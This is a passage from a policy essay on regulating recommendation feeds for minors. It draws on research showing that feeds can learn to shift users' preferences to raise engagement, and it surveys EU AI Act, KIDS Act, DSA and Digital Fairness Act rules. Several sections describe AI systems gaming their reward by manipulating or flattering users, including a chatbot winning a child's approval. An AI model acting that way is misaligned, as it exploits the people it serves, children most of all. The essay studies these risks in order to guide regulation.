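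Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to measure how far a feed shifts people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. The simulated users adjusted their tastes towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. The researchers scored the items each user chose against three sets of preferences: those the user held at the time, those the user began with, and those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They called the last of these "natural" preferences.

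| Feed | Engagement (preferences at the time) | Same choices, starting preferences | Same choices, "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run feed without a penalty earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. But its users ended up choosing things that, judged by their original preferences, were worth nothing to them on balance. A company that looked only at engagement would have considered this a great success. The short-sighted feed moved users in the same direction, though less far.

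Both papers acknowledge that these experiments are limited because the researchers wrote the users' susceptibility into the simulation. The results are good evidence that long-run training will exploit a weakness if there is one, but they don't show how strong the weakness is in real people.

### Why short-sighted software is not always safe

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that limiting a system's horizon to one step does not always stop it from learning to change its users. The limit is the natural remedy because changing a user increases reward only in later steps, which a system with a one-step horizon is not trained to maximise.

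Researchers designed a simple game in which software plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and adds a full point in the next, so a learner trained only on the current round should learn never to cooperate. Ordinary learners trained this way did learn not to cooperate. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations trained with this selection process often cooperated. Each learner was still trained only on the current round, but the selection favoured those whose earlier moves had improved their current position.

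The failure also occurred without selection. In a separate test, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner seldom changed its move, it had usually also cooperated in the round before, and its update assigned the reward from that earlier move to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues then tried selection in a simple simulated news feed, where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic and satisfied users came back more often. With selection, the feed learned more quickly to predict clicks, but users' interests also changed faster and more overall. The mix of users changed too, until a single type dominated. A feed can improve its predictions by driving away people who are hard to predict. This matters for minors because a measure of average satisfaction would then leave out the children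 who had gone.

Platforms' A/B tests resemble this selection process. When a company tests two short-sighted feeds for a month and keeps the one that earned more engagement, it is selecting for engagement over the whole month. If that feed won because it changed its users, the company has adopted a feed that shifts preferences, yet its engineers could truthfully testify that the model predicts only the next click. A rule on horizons would therefore have to cover the tests a company uses to choose between models as well as the training of each one.

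### Evidence from real feeds

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommendation systems manipulate preferences in practice. An experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives part of the answer. Switching on the ranked feed changed adults' political views and which accounts they followed.

The ranking that X has described optimises for short-term results, so the shift in users may have been a side effect, not something the software learned to cause because it improved those results. To detect whether a system has learned to change its users, a researcher would need to compare two feeds that differ only in how far ahead they optimise, then ask users in both groups what they want once they have spent some weeks away from the app. Platforms could run this test more easily than anyone else.

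Recommenders built on language models may be able to influence users in another way, because they can talk to users as well as choose items for them. Companies train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the European Commission warns that software can learn to game this kind of training through manipulation. A chatbot rewarded for a child's approval could win more of it by making better suggestions or by flattering the child into liking the ones it made. Researchers would have to measure how often deployed recommenders of this kind use such flattery, because the simulated news feeds can't show it.

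### Three limits a regulator could demand

A short horizon is the easiest limit to state. A regulator could require that feeds for minors maximise only the response to the current item, with the discount factor γ set to 0. The rule would need to define a step in minutes or items. Otherwise, a company could treat a whole evening as one step, and its software could still use the first ten videos to alter a child's mood.

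This limit has significant drawbacks. If Y is the guitar lesson, a short-sighted feed never shows it, because X always earns more at the next step. Optimising for long-term user value therefore requires a long horizon. A short horizon also removes a restraint on the company, because software trained only on the next response would not account for a delayed loss like the one Facebook saw from extra notifications.

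Krueger and colleagues tried to keep learning algorithms optimising only for the short term by constantly moving them between separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made to people. This brought cooperation close to normal levels in the game but did not work in the news feed.

A second possibility is to let the software look ahead but penalise it for moving users away from a baseline. In the small example, Y shifts the girl's response by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. If the company subtracts λ times this shift from the reward, Y loses over two showings when λ is above 0.6. Over ten showings, a single penalty would need a λ above 7 to make Y lose, because the benefit of having changed her keeps growing. If the penalty is applied again at every later showing, any λ above 0.8 is enough, however long the horizon. A rule that required a penalty without specifying how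 it accumulates would therefore achieve very little.

In the table, users' choices under the long-run feed with a penalty stayed close to what their earlier selves would have valued. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than in the long-run feed without a penalty, a drop few companies would consider slight. The loss was about 8% compared with the ordinary short-sighted feed, which is the fairer comparison for most platforms today.

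Preference shifts also have to be estimated, because preferences cannot be observed directly. The researchers trained a model on simulated users' past choices and used it to predict how their preferences would change under a new feed. The model ranked the feeds correctly but overestimated the worst one, the long-run feed without a penalty, giving it a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. If the same held for real users, a regulator could use such a model to compare two feeds but should not write a numerical cap on preference shifts into law.

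Choosing a baseline is harder still. If the baseline is a user's starting preferences, every change is suspect. A baseline of "natural" preferences allows for some change, but it oddly assumes that a person shown random items develops naturally. In the simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained feeds.

A third approach removes the reward for changing people without punishing change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, which are easy to manipulate and for which nobody can write down a good reward. Its main example of a delicate part is a user's preferences. The software then counts only the benefits of an action that do not come from changing the delicate parts. In the small example, it would value both showings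 of Y as if the girl had not changed, at 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and would choose X, which earns 1.0. The software can still respond to changes in her preferences. If her friends had already made her enthusiastic about Y, the first showing would be worth 0.9 and the feed would recommend it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this method in the same toy news feed that Krueger and colleagues had used. Users' interests drifted more slowly, predictions stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained, and even a feed that chose topics at random caused some, because the simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part is what the researchers call stable, meaning that unintended influence seldom damages it. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and face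 influences from many sides. A 13-year-old's view of her own body is probably much less stable, so the method may protect minors least in the areas where they most need protection.

Enforcement would face two further difficulties. First, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify how much of a feed's reward passed through users' preferences, so a company must rely on assumptions or a simulated model of its users. Second, somebody has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues allowed the system to influence users' loyalty to the service, because they thought a good service deserves to win it. But one of the things a law on minors most needs to protect is how often a child feels she has to come back.

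Kasirzadeh and Evans attribute the risk to the combination of software that learns how one recommendation affects the success of later ones and a company that defines success as engagement. A rule could forbid companies to maximise minors' engagement over any long period, whether in training or in choosing between models, while still allowing long-run training for other goals, such as progress on the guitar. Some risk would remain. For example, if the reward is how highly a girl rates her feed, the software can still increase its reward by making her easier to please. Measured skill is a safer goal because she cannot acquire a skill merely by lowering her standards.

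### The ban on manipulation in the EU AI Act

None of these technical limits is law, but the EU's AI Act already prohibits some manipulative systems whatever their design. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its prohibitions could cover a feed. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative techniques used on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

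The European Commission published guidelines that month on how it interprets both. These guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and are separate from the Commission's DSA guidelines on minors. A regulator has to establish every element in the table.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | A 13-year-old's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An AI system on the market or in use | The same | Met if machine learning ranks the posts |
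| Conduct | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability, here one due to age | Disputed for ordinary ranking, and stronger if the feed was built around children's weak self-control |
| Effect | Behaviour materially distorted because the person is much less able to make an informed decision | Behaviour materially distorted | Easier to show under (b) |
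| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | The same | The hardest element to prove |

The ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Commission does not require that any human intended the manipulation. It accepts that manipulative techniques that software learns by itself can fall under the ban. Otherwise platforms might escape it, since no engineer sets out to give a child an unhealthy interest. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable steps against likely harm.

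This distinction resembles the one the computer scientists draw between an incentive and a side effect. If a short-sighted feed shifts a boy's tastes, the company can plausibly call the shift incidental. If the company trained its feed on a year of his watch time, and the feed earned more by shifting his tastes, that claim is much weaker. The evidence would be in how the company trained and selected its models, which a regulator can learn only by inspecting them.

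Article 5(1)(b) suits minors better. It applies to everyone under 18 and has no requirement about informed decisions, because the Commission considers children less able to make them. One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A video feed that learned to space out its best clips to keep a child swiping would be hard to distinguish from this game.

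A platform could reply that its feed works the same way on adults. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence when a system exploits people regardless of their particular vulnerability, so this defence could move the case to that provision, where a violation is harder to prove. The best rebuttal would be a company document showing that the platform knew its feed affected teenagers more strongly. The Commission treats a company as exploiting poorer people if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them serious harm, but does nothing, and the same reasoning ought to extend to age.

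### Where the harm threshold bites

Many preference shifts will not reach the threshold of significant harm. Suppose a feed turns a 15-year-old from football to celebrity gossip because gossip holds him longer. The software has changed him for the company's benefit, which is what worries the researchers, yet Article 5 almost certainly permits it. A stronger case would be a feed that spends months leading a girl towards dieting videos, after which she develops an eating disorder. The Commission lists eating disorders, depression and self-harm among the serious harms that addictive systems may cause in young people, so this case could meet the threshold if a regulator can connect the disorder to the feed.

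The difficult cases lie between these two. A boy who watches until two in the morning loses sleep and does worse at school. The Commission mentions both consequences in its example of the addictive game, but it also distinguishes such practices from the legitimate pursuit of engagement. To classify his case, a regulator would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Harm may be unacceptable for children even if it would be acceptable for adults.

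One example in the guidelines resembles a feed: a music service that detects its listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission thinks this is unlikely to cause significant harm. That judgment depends largely on the condition about depressing songs, which the TikTok feeds that Amnesty recorded would not have met. A company that wanted to avoid breaching Article 5 could therefore start by limiting repetition, which costs less than redesigning its training.

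The law lets a regulator act before a child has been hurt, provided that a causal link is plausible and harm is reasonably likely. Still, a platform will point to the small average effects in studies of adolescents' mental health. It may also argue that a particular girl was depressed for reasons it could not have foreseen, and the guidelines exclude harm from such outside causes. In the guidelines, the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because the fines are so high, but it recommends precaution when children may suffer serious harm and the evidence is uncertain.

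Enforcement adds to the uncertainty because national authorities supervise most of Article 5, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this arrangement as highly fragmented. The Commission itself enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. EU consumer law also covers manipulative commercial practices and does not require significant harm. For the boy who moved from football to gossip, the DSA and consumer law are both more promising than Article 5, which is better kept for feeds that put children in serious danger.

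### Manipulation, persuasion and growing up

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by three signs: manipulation is usually covert, tends to serve the manipulator at the other person's expense, and happens without that person's free agreement. Persuasion is open about its aims and lets people weigh what they are told. The Commission counts personalised recommendations as persuasion if they rest on transparent algorithms, users' preferences and controls.

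These signs work reasonably well for adults but less well for a 13-year-old, who may not know that a feed is personalised at all. A paragraph in the settings menu may make an algorithm transparent in law without helping her understand it. She may also consent without understanding what she is agreeing to, and it is odd to ask whether a feed overrode her considered preferences when she is still forming them.

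A stricter test would ask whether a system chooses recommendations partly for how they will change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans say, roughly, that a feed exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have recommended had its choices not affected the user's preferences. This definition is precise, but it also describes what good teachers do. A teacher picks a pupil's first novel partly for the taste it may create, and would pick a different one if books didn't change children.

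A teacher differs from a company running a feed in why she wants to change a child and how she does it. She is supposed to act for the pupil's good, and she answers to a school and to parents if she doesn't. A novel or a guitar lesson works by giving the child an understanding or a skill that remains after the child deletes the app. Unpredictable rewards work just as well if the child learns nothing, and their benefit goes to the company. Motive and method don't settle every case, since a company can sincerely believe that its videos are good for children, but a regulator can find evidence of both.

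Asking the child whether she is glad of the change is less reliable than it sounds, because a successful preference shift produces someone who approves of it. The girl who now finishes 90% of the Y videos may rate them highly whether they teach guitar or dieting. Her earlier preferences are also a poor standard, since judging a sixteen-year-old by what she wanted at ten would count most of growing up as damage. A fairer test might compare children who used the feed with others of the same age who used a plain feed, after both groups had spent some weeks away from the app. This would show what the feed had changed, and people could then argue about whether the change was good.

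Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and argue that the first is often better because people should remain free to change their minds for good reasons. This distinction affects which technical limit suits minors. Penalising a system for changes in its users' preferences gives it an incentive to keep a 13-year-old's interests the same, perhaps by withholding a video that would have made her curious about something new. If the objective ignores such changes, the system has no incentive to prevent them, and she can outgrow her old interests without triggering a penalty.

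## Rules on endless feeds, autoplay and time limits

A company can keep a teenager watching longer without changing what its feed recommends, by removing the points at which she would otherwise decide whether to go on. Television programmes and magazines end, but an endless feed always has another video below the last one, and autoplay starts it for her.

Suppose a girl watches 30-second videos that play automatically, and she has a 2% chance of leaving after each one. She will watch 50 on average, which takes 25 minutes. The table shows how long she would stay if the company kept the same videos in the same order and changed only how it delivered them. The percentages are invented.

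| How the videos reach her | Chance that she leaves | Average videos | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each starts by itself | 2% after each video | 50 | 25 |
| The same, with a pause every 20 videos that she can swipe away | A further 3% at each pause | 47 | 24 |
| The same, with a pause every 20 videos that makes her think | A further 30% at each pause | 31 | 16 |
| She taps to start each one | 5% after each video | 20 | 10 |

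A law that only required a break every 20 videos would allow either pause, even though one shortens her visit by nine minutes and the other by less than two.

Rules on presentation also appeal to lawmakers because they are easier to check than rules on ranking. Anyone with a phone can see whether a video starts by itself, but the weights in a ranking score are on the company's servers.

The few experiments on such features support the idea behind these rules. In *Coco's Videos* (2018), Alexis Hiniker and colleagues gave 24 families with preschool children a video player on which the child planned what to watch. When the player continued to more videos after the plan ended, children watched for longer, were less likely to stop on their own, and needed their parents to intervene more often. Locking the screen at the end of the plan did not shorten viewing. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix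 Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning autoplay off shortened the sessions and daily viewing of 76 American users. Neither study involved teenagers or a feed of short videos, so the size of the effect on TikTok or Instagram is unknown.

Pauses can work too, at least for people who want them. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait a moment before another app opens. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the other app. But they had installed one sec to use their phones less, and a 14-year-old who faces a compulsory pause may only want it to end.

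### What Article 9 would forbid

Article 9 of the proposed EU KIDS Act applies to social media and video-sharing platforms. It forbids any design or practice that is "intended or likely" to lead minors to use them compulsively or too much. As Galissaire summarises it, the article names several such designs:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks;
- notifications meant to pull minors back to the service;
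- rewards for posting or livestreaming;
- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or risk losing a benefit.

The words "without meaningful breaks" suggest that a feed may be endless if it pauses now and then, but LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, describes the proposal as banning infinite scrolling altogether. It is unclear whether such pauses would also make autoplay acceptable.

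Notifications are harder to classify than videos. A message from a classmate and an alert about missed popular clips both bring a girl back to an app, but only the alert exists for that purpose. Regulators will find it easier to enforce a rule about when notifications are sent. LaCasse lists push notifications during sleeping hours among the practices that the proposal would ban, and a regulator could check for these by noting when they arrive on a phone.

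The item on losing benefits fits streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has used a service and reset to zero after a missed day. A streak gives users a reason to open the app even on days when nothing on it interests them. However, Dreyer points out that messaging services fall outside the proposal's definition of a social network, so streaks in a pure messaging app would probably not be covered.

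As with California's AB 1709, much depends on whether a listed feature is unlawful in itself or only if the regulator also shows that it meets the general test. The Parliament and the Council could settle this with one sentence.

Most of these ideas are not new. According to the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, a recital in the DSA already refers to interface design that may "stimulate behavioural addictions". The Commission's guidelines on minors also recommend turning autoplay off by default. But according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create duties.

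### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and it would cover any business that deals with consumers, regardless of their age.

Article 17 covers addictive design. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It mainly requires companies to let people switch such features off.

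Consumer law usually concerns purchases, and scrolling a feed is not a purchase. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the DFA covers scrolling by treating the decision to keep using a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. A breach of the new digital duties would also be unfair in itself, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so a regulator would not have to show separately that a missing off switch had distorted anyone's choices. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Companies would have 12 months to comply once the law was in force, which the blog describes as short for redesigning so many interfaces.

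| | EU KIDS Act, Article 9 | DFA, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Minors, and anyone whom the company has not established to be an adult | All consumers |
| Which companies | Social media and video-sharing platforms | Businesses that offer such features to consumers |
| What makes a design addictive | It is intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors | It can encourage compulsive or excessive use |
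| What the company must do | Not design or run the service that way | Mainly, provide an off switch |

A company must therefore protect a 16-year-old from an endless feed whether or not she asks, while a 19-year-old who has proved her age has to turn it off herself. This distinction is defensible because adults are entitled to decide how to spend their time, and the case for overriding a person's choices is strongest for those still learning to control their impulses. The European Parliament had asked for something in between for minors. In November 2025 it called for a ban on the most harmful practices and wanted others, including infinite scrolling and autoplay, off by default, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

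### The Commission's reasons and its estimate of the harm

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues in its explanatory memorandum that digital technology lets unfair practices reach consumers on a large scale and endangers their mental and physical wellbeing as well as their finances. The 2005 directive predates the attention economy. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's 2024 review of existing consumer law found it neither clear nor effective enough against designs that induce digital addiction. On minors, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in May 2026 that "the question is whether social media should have access to young people" (Malay Mail (2026)).

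The Commission estimates that the DFA would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, about €30 for each person in the EU. That figure covers the whole proposal, which also deals with deceptive interfaces, influencer marketing, games and subscriptions. It doesn't show how much Article 17 would achieve alone, or how much of the benefit would go to minors. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the estimate includes the value of lost time, which is hard to measure because someone has to decide what an hour is worth and which hours of scrolling people would rather have spent differently.

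The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights network EDRi, finds this reasoning hard to accept because the law is meant to correct business models that depend on attention. She has a point about the business models, but the concern for users is more reasonable because some people like autoplay.

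She also cites the public consultation on the law, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features. This is weak evidence of what Europeans want, because the figure covers only people who both answered the consultation and supported such action.

Her comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive. EU law gave people a choice about tracking, companies made the choice tedious, and the public came to blame the law. The same could happen with an off switch for autoplay. She also worries that a company might use the switch as a defence, arguing that the feature isn't manipulative because users can turn it off, although the DFA separately prohibits manipulative interfaces. Parliament could prevent this by stating that an off switch never makes an otherwise unlawful design lawful.

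Industry groups object to the definition of addictive design. Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls it a "made-up category" in an ITIF (2026) statement. He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause it, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could as easily cover books and television. LaCasse reports that the lobbying group CCIA Europe complains of overlap and duplication. Galissaire notes that the KIDS Act mostly relies on the authorities that already enforce the DSA and the AI Act, which avoids creating new institutions. But she thinks coordination will become more important, because the same feature may fall under all three laws and possibly consumer law.

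The overlap between these laws seems manageable for a company, which can satisfy them all by following the strictest. It is worse for a parent who wants to complain about one app and has to work out which authority is responsible.

### Limits on time

Legislators who doubt that addictive design can be defined may prefer to limit time instead, as the EU KIDS Act would for children under 15. Parents could open a supervised account for a child of 13 or 14, who could then use the service for at most an hour a day. Dreyer notes that parents could shorten this limit but not extend it. Children from 3 to 12 would have the same daily limit on video services made for them, with recommendations and search switched off. The limit would end when a child turned 15.

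Virginia's SB 854, passed in 2025, limited users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent chose a different limit. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The trade group NetChoice challenged it on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge suspended its enforcement early that year.

In China, parents can turn on a "minor mode" that works across the whole phone, linking it with its apps and app store. In August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft that proposed a separate time limit for each age group and no use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The agency issued final guidelines in November 2024.

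| | Who | Daily limit | May a parent raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Ages 13 and 14, on supervised accounts | 1 hour on each service | No |
| Virginia's SB 854 (suspended in early 2026) | Under 16 | 1 hour on each service | Yes |
| California's SB 976 | Under 18, with a parent's consent to the feed | 1 hour of the addictive feed | Yes |
| China's minor mode (2023 draft) | Under 8; 8 to 15; 16 and 17 | 40 minutes; 1 hour; 2 hours on the phone | Yes |

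Because the European limit applies to each service separately, a 14-year-old with supervised accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube could spend three hours a day on them. She might also keep watching without an account where a platform allows it, as YouTube does, because the KIDS Act's age limits apply to accounts. The Chinese approach closes both gaps by limiting use of the phone itself, but this gives the phone's software control over everything a child does on it, and an hour of homework counts toward the limit just as an hour of clips does.

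A time limit also treats all minutes alike. An hour a girl spends learning guitar from videos counts the same as an hour she regrets, so the limit gives a company no reason to improve what it shows her. If anything, a company that gets only one hour of her day has a reason to show her whatever will bring her back the next day.

Most time limits on social media have been reminders, and the best-known measurement of one showed little effect. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes, after which they could enter a passcode and continue. Kentucky's lawsuit against the company quotes internal documents that became readable in October 2024 because the state had redacted its complaint badly. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported that, in TikTok's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. The company judged the tool partly by whether it improved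 public trust through media coverage, and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context, though the usage figures could be accurate even if the quotations are misleading.

People respond more to limits they set themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of about 2,000 American adults an app for setting daily limits on their own phones. Those who got it spent 22 minutes a day less (about 16%) on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. These volunteers are not comparable with TikTok's teenagers, but the contrast suggests that a passcode prompt is close to the weakest limit a company can offer.

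Children look for ways around compulsory time limits. From 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* and found that heavy gaming did not become less common. They could not separate minors from adults, so they may have missed some effect on children. Still, this is a poor result for one of the strictest time limits any large country had tried, and a child who can borrow a parent's account can get around a cap on social media too.

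### Proving "intended or likely"

Article 9 is easier for regulators to apply than it first appears. They only have to show that a design is intended or likely to encourage excessive use, so they don't need to find a child with a diagnosis. This answers part of ITIF's objection, because a law can restrict a design that keeps children up at night whether or not doctors call the result an addiction.

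Intention is the harder of the two to prove. The TikTok manager's remark shows that the company did not want the prompt to reduce use, but not that it wanted children to use the app excessively. Its lawyers would say that every business hopes its customers will stay. A regulator would need more specific evidence, such as a memo approving streaks after staff had warned that anxious children were getting up early to maintain theirs.

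Likelihood can be tested, but "compulsive" and "excessive" need different tests. A child who watches football videos for five hours in a day may be overdoing it without feeling any compulsion. Another may be unable to stop opening an app, yet spend under 15 minutes a day on it, because each of 80 visits lasts ten seconds. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission, in a preliminary finding against TikTok, cited the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. These are sensible indicators of compulsion, and companies already record both.

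A company could answer much of the question by turning off autoplay, endless scrolling and return notifications for a random group of teenagers for three months. If 10% of teenagers normally use the app after midnight on most school nights, and removing the features would reduce this to 9%, the company would need about 13,500 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is easy for a large platform. The company would have to remove the features together as well as one at a time, since each may have little effect alone. It should also ask the teenagers whether they had stayed longer than they meant to, because it cannot tell from usage logs whether someone is enjoying the app or struggling to stop.

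Only companies can test how autoplay affects minors on the real service, so it matters who is at a disadvantage when no test has been done. According to LaCasse, von der Leyen says the KIDS Act shifts the burden of proof to platforms, which would have to show that their design is safe. Unless the final text says so clearly, a company would be better off not testing its autoplay on minors. A clear rule would instead put a company that never ran such tests in a weak position.

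No experiment can show how much use is excessive. ITIF is right to object to that word, since a good novel also encourages people to read past their bedtime. But a novelist does not test which version of the next chapter keeps each reader up and rewrite it to match. The Commission seems to have this difference in mind, but a test based only on the amount of use does not capture it. A law would be easier to defend if it dropped "excessive" and covered designs that make minors stay longer than they intended, or use the app when they are supposed to be asleep.

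### Complying in form only

A company that wanted to keep teenagers watching could satisfy a loose reading of these rules fairly easily. It could add a pause that ends with the same swipe that brings the next video, replace a streak with a "weekly goal" that has the same effect, or rewrite an alert about popular clips so that it appears to come from a friend. A ban on moving automatically to the next video would hardly affect TikTok, where a video normally repeats until the viewer swipes. Under the DFA, a company could put the off switch four menus deep and ask teenagers every week whether they want their "full experience" back.

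The DFA has some defences against this. It bans deceptive designs such as repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicating ways of refusing. Article 29 prohibits any conduct that undermines the new digital duties, and Sibony and colleagues report that the Commission could update the rules on addictive design without a new law. The KIDS Act relies more on inspection. Platforms would submit compliance plans, and an independent auditor would examine new products, according to LaCasse.

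An auditor still needs a standard for what makes a break meaningful. Length is a bad standard, because a ten-second pause with a countdown to the next video builds anticipation. A better one is the share of minors who stop watching at the break, which companies could report separately for late at night. In the invented example, the two pauses look alike on screen, but ten times as many viewers leave at one as at the other. A fixed quota for how many minors must stop would be crude, since plenty of teenagers have good reasons to keep watching.

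The preschool experiment suggests another standard. The children did best when the player didn't interfere with their own plans, and locking the screen gave no further benefit. An app could ask a teenager at the start how long she wants to stay, stop the feed at that point, and make her begin a new session if she changed her mind. Many would choose a long limit, such as three hours, but the company would then have a record of how long each of them intended to stay, which a regulator needs to tell whether the feed kept them longer.

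## General duties to prevent harm, and lawsuits

A company that has to drop streaks can replace them with another feature that works the same way. Legislators can avoid this problem by letting the company choose the data, objective and design and holding it responsible for the result. In the EU and Britain, companies must look for risks in advance and reduce them, and a regulator checks whether they have done so. The US Congress has not imposed a duty of this kind, so states and families have sued over harm that has already happened.

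### From risk assessment to fine

Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that minors can use, except those run by small businesses, to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The Commission interprets this duty in its guidelines on minors. Articles 34 and 35 add duties for the largest platforms, and other articles provide for audits and enforcement.

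1. The company assesses its risks at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to affect them critically. Article 34 covers risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and the company must consider how its recommender system contributes to them.
2. It reduces those risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Article 35 lists options, including changes to the recommender system, but the company chooses among them.
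3. An independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks its compliance every year. If the auditor finds fault, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.
4. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings, demand documents and issue preliminary findings. The company may then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators, as IT-Online explains.
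5. During the proceedings, the company may offer commitments to change its service. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the case can close without a finding of breach.
6. Otherwise the Commission may decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, the maximum would be roughly $12 billion.

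The Commission has already used commitments to remove one feature that encouraged compulsive use. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching videos, because TikTok had launched the scheme without assessing its risks. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and that August the Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw it permanently from the EU. But TikTok could drop the points without changing the rest of the app. Changing the feed would be a much bigger concession because TikTok's business depends on it.

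### The three Commission cases

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission told TikTok that it provisionally considered the app's addictive design a breach of the DSA, because it combined infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constantly rewarding users with new content puts them into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour. TikTok's risk assessment ignored signs of compulsive behaviour in the company's own records, such as how much minors used the app at night.

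The Commission also criticised TikTok's remedies, saying that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls required time and skill from parents. The first criticism is consistent with the internal test quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit, in which TikTok's 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by only 1.4%.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective breaks and adapting its recommender system. "Over time" could mean that TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, or that it should stop the scrolling after a user has scrolled for a while. In its public statement, the Commission also does not explain how the recommender system should change, though its confidential findings may be more specific.

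TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Gizmodo. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that TikTok had to change its design in Europe to protect minors, The Journal reported.

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay on both apps and found that Meta had not done enough about the risks to users' mental health, including children's. The finding against TikTok now looks less like a judgement about one unusually absorbing app. If the Commission confirms both findings, any large platform with an endless feed will have reason to expect the same treatment.

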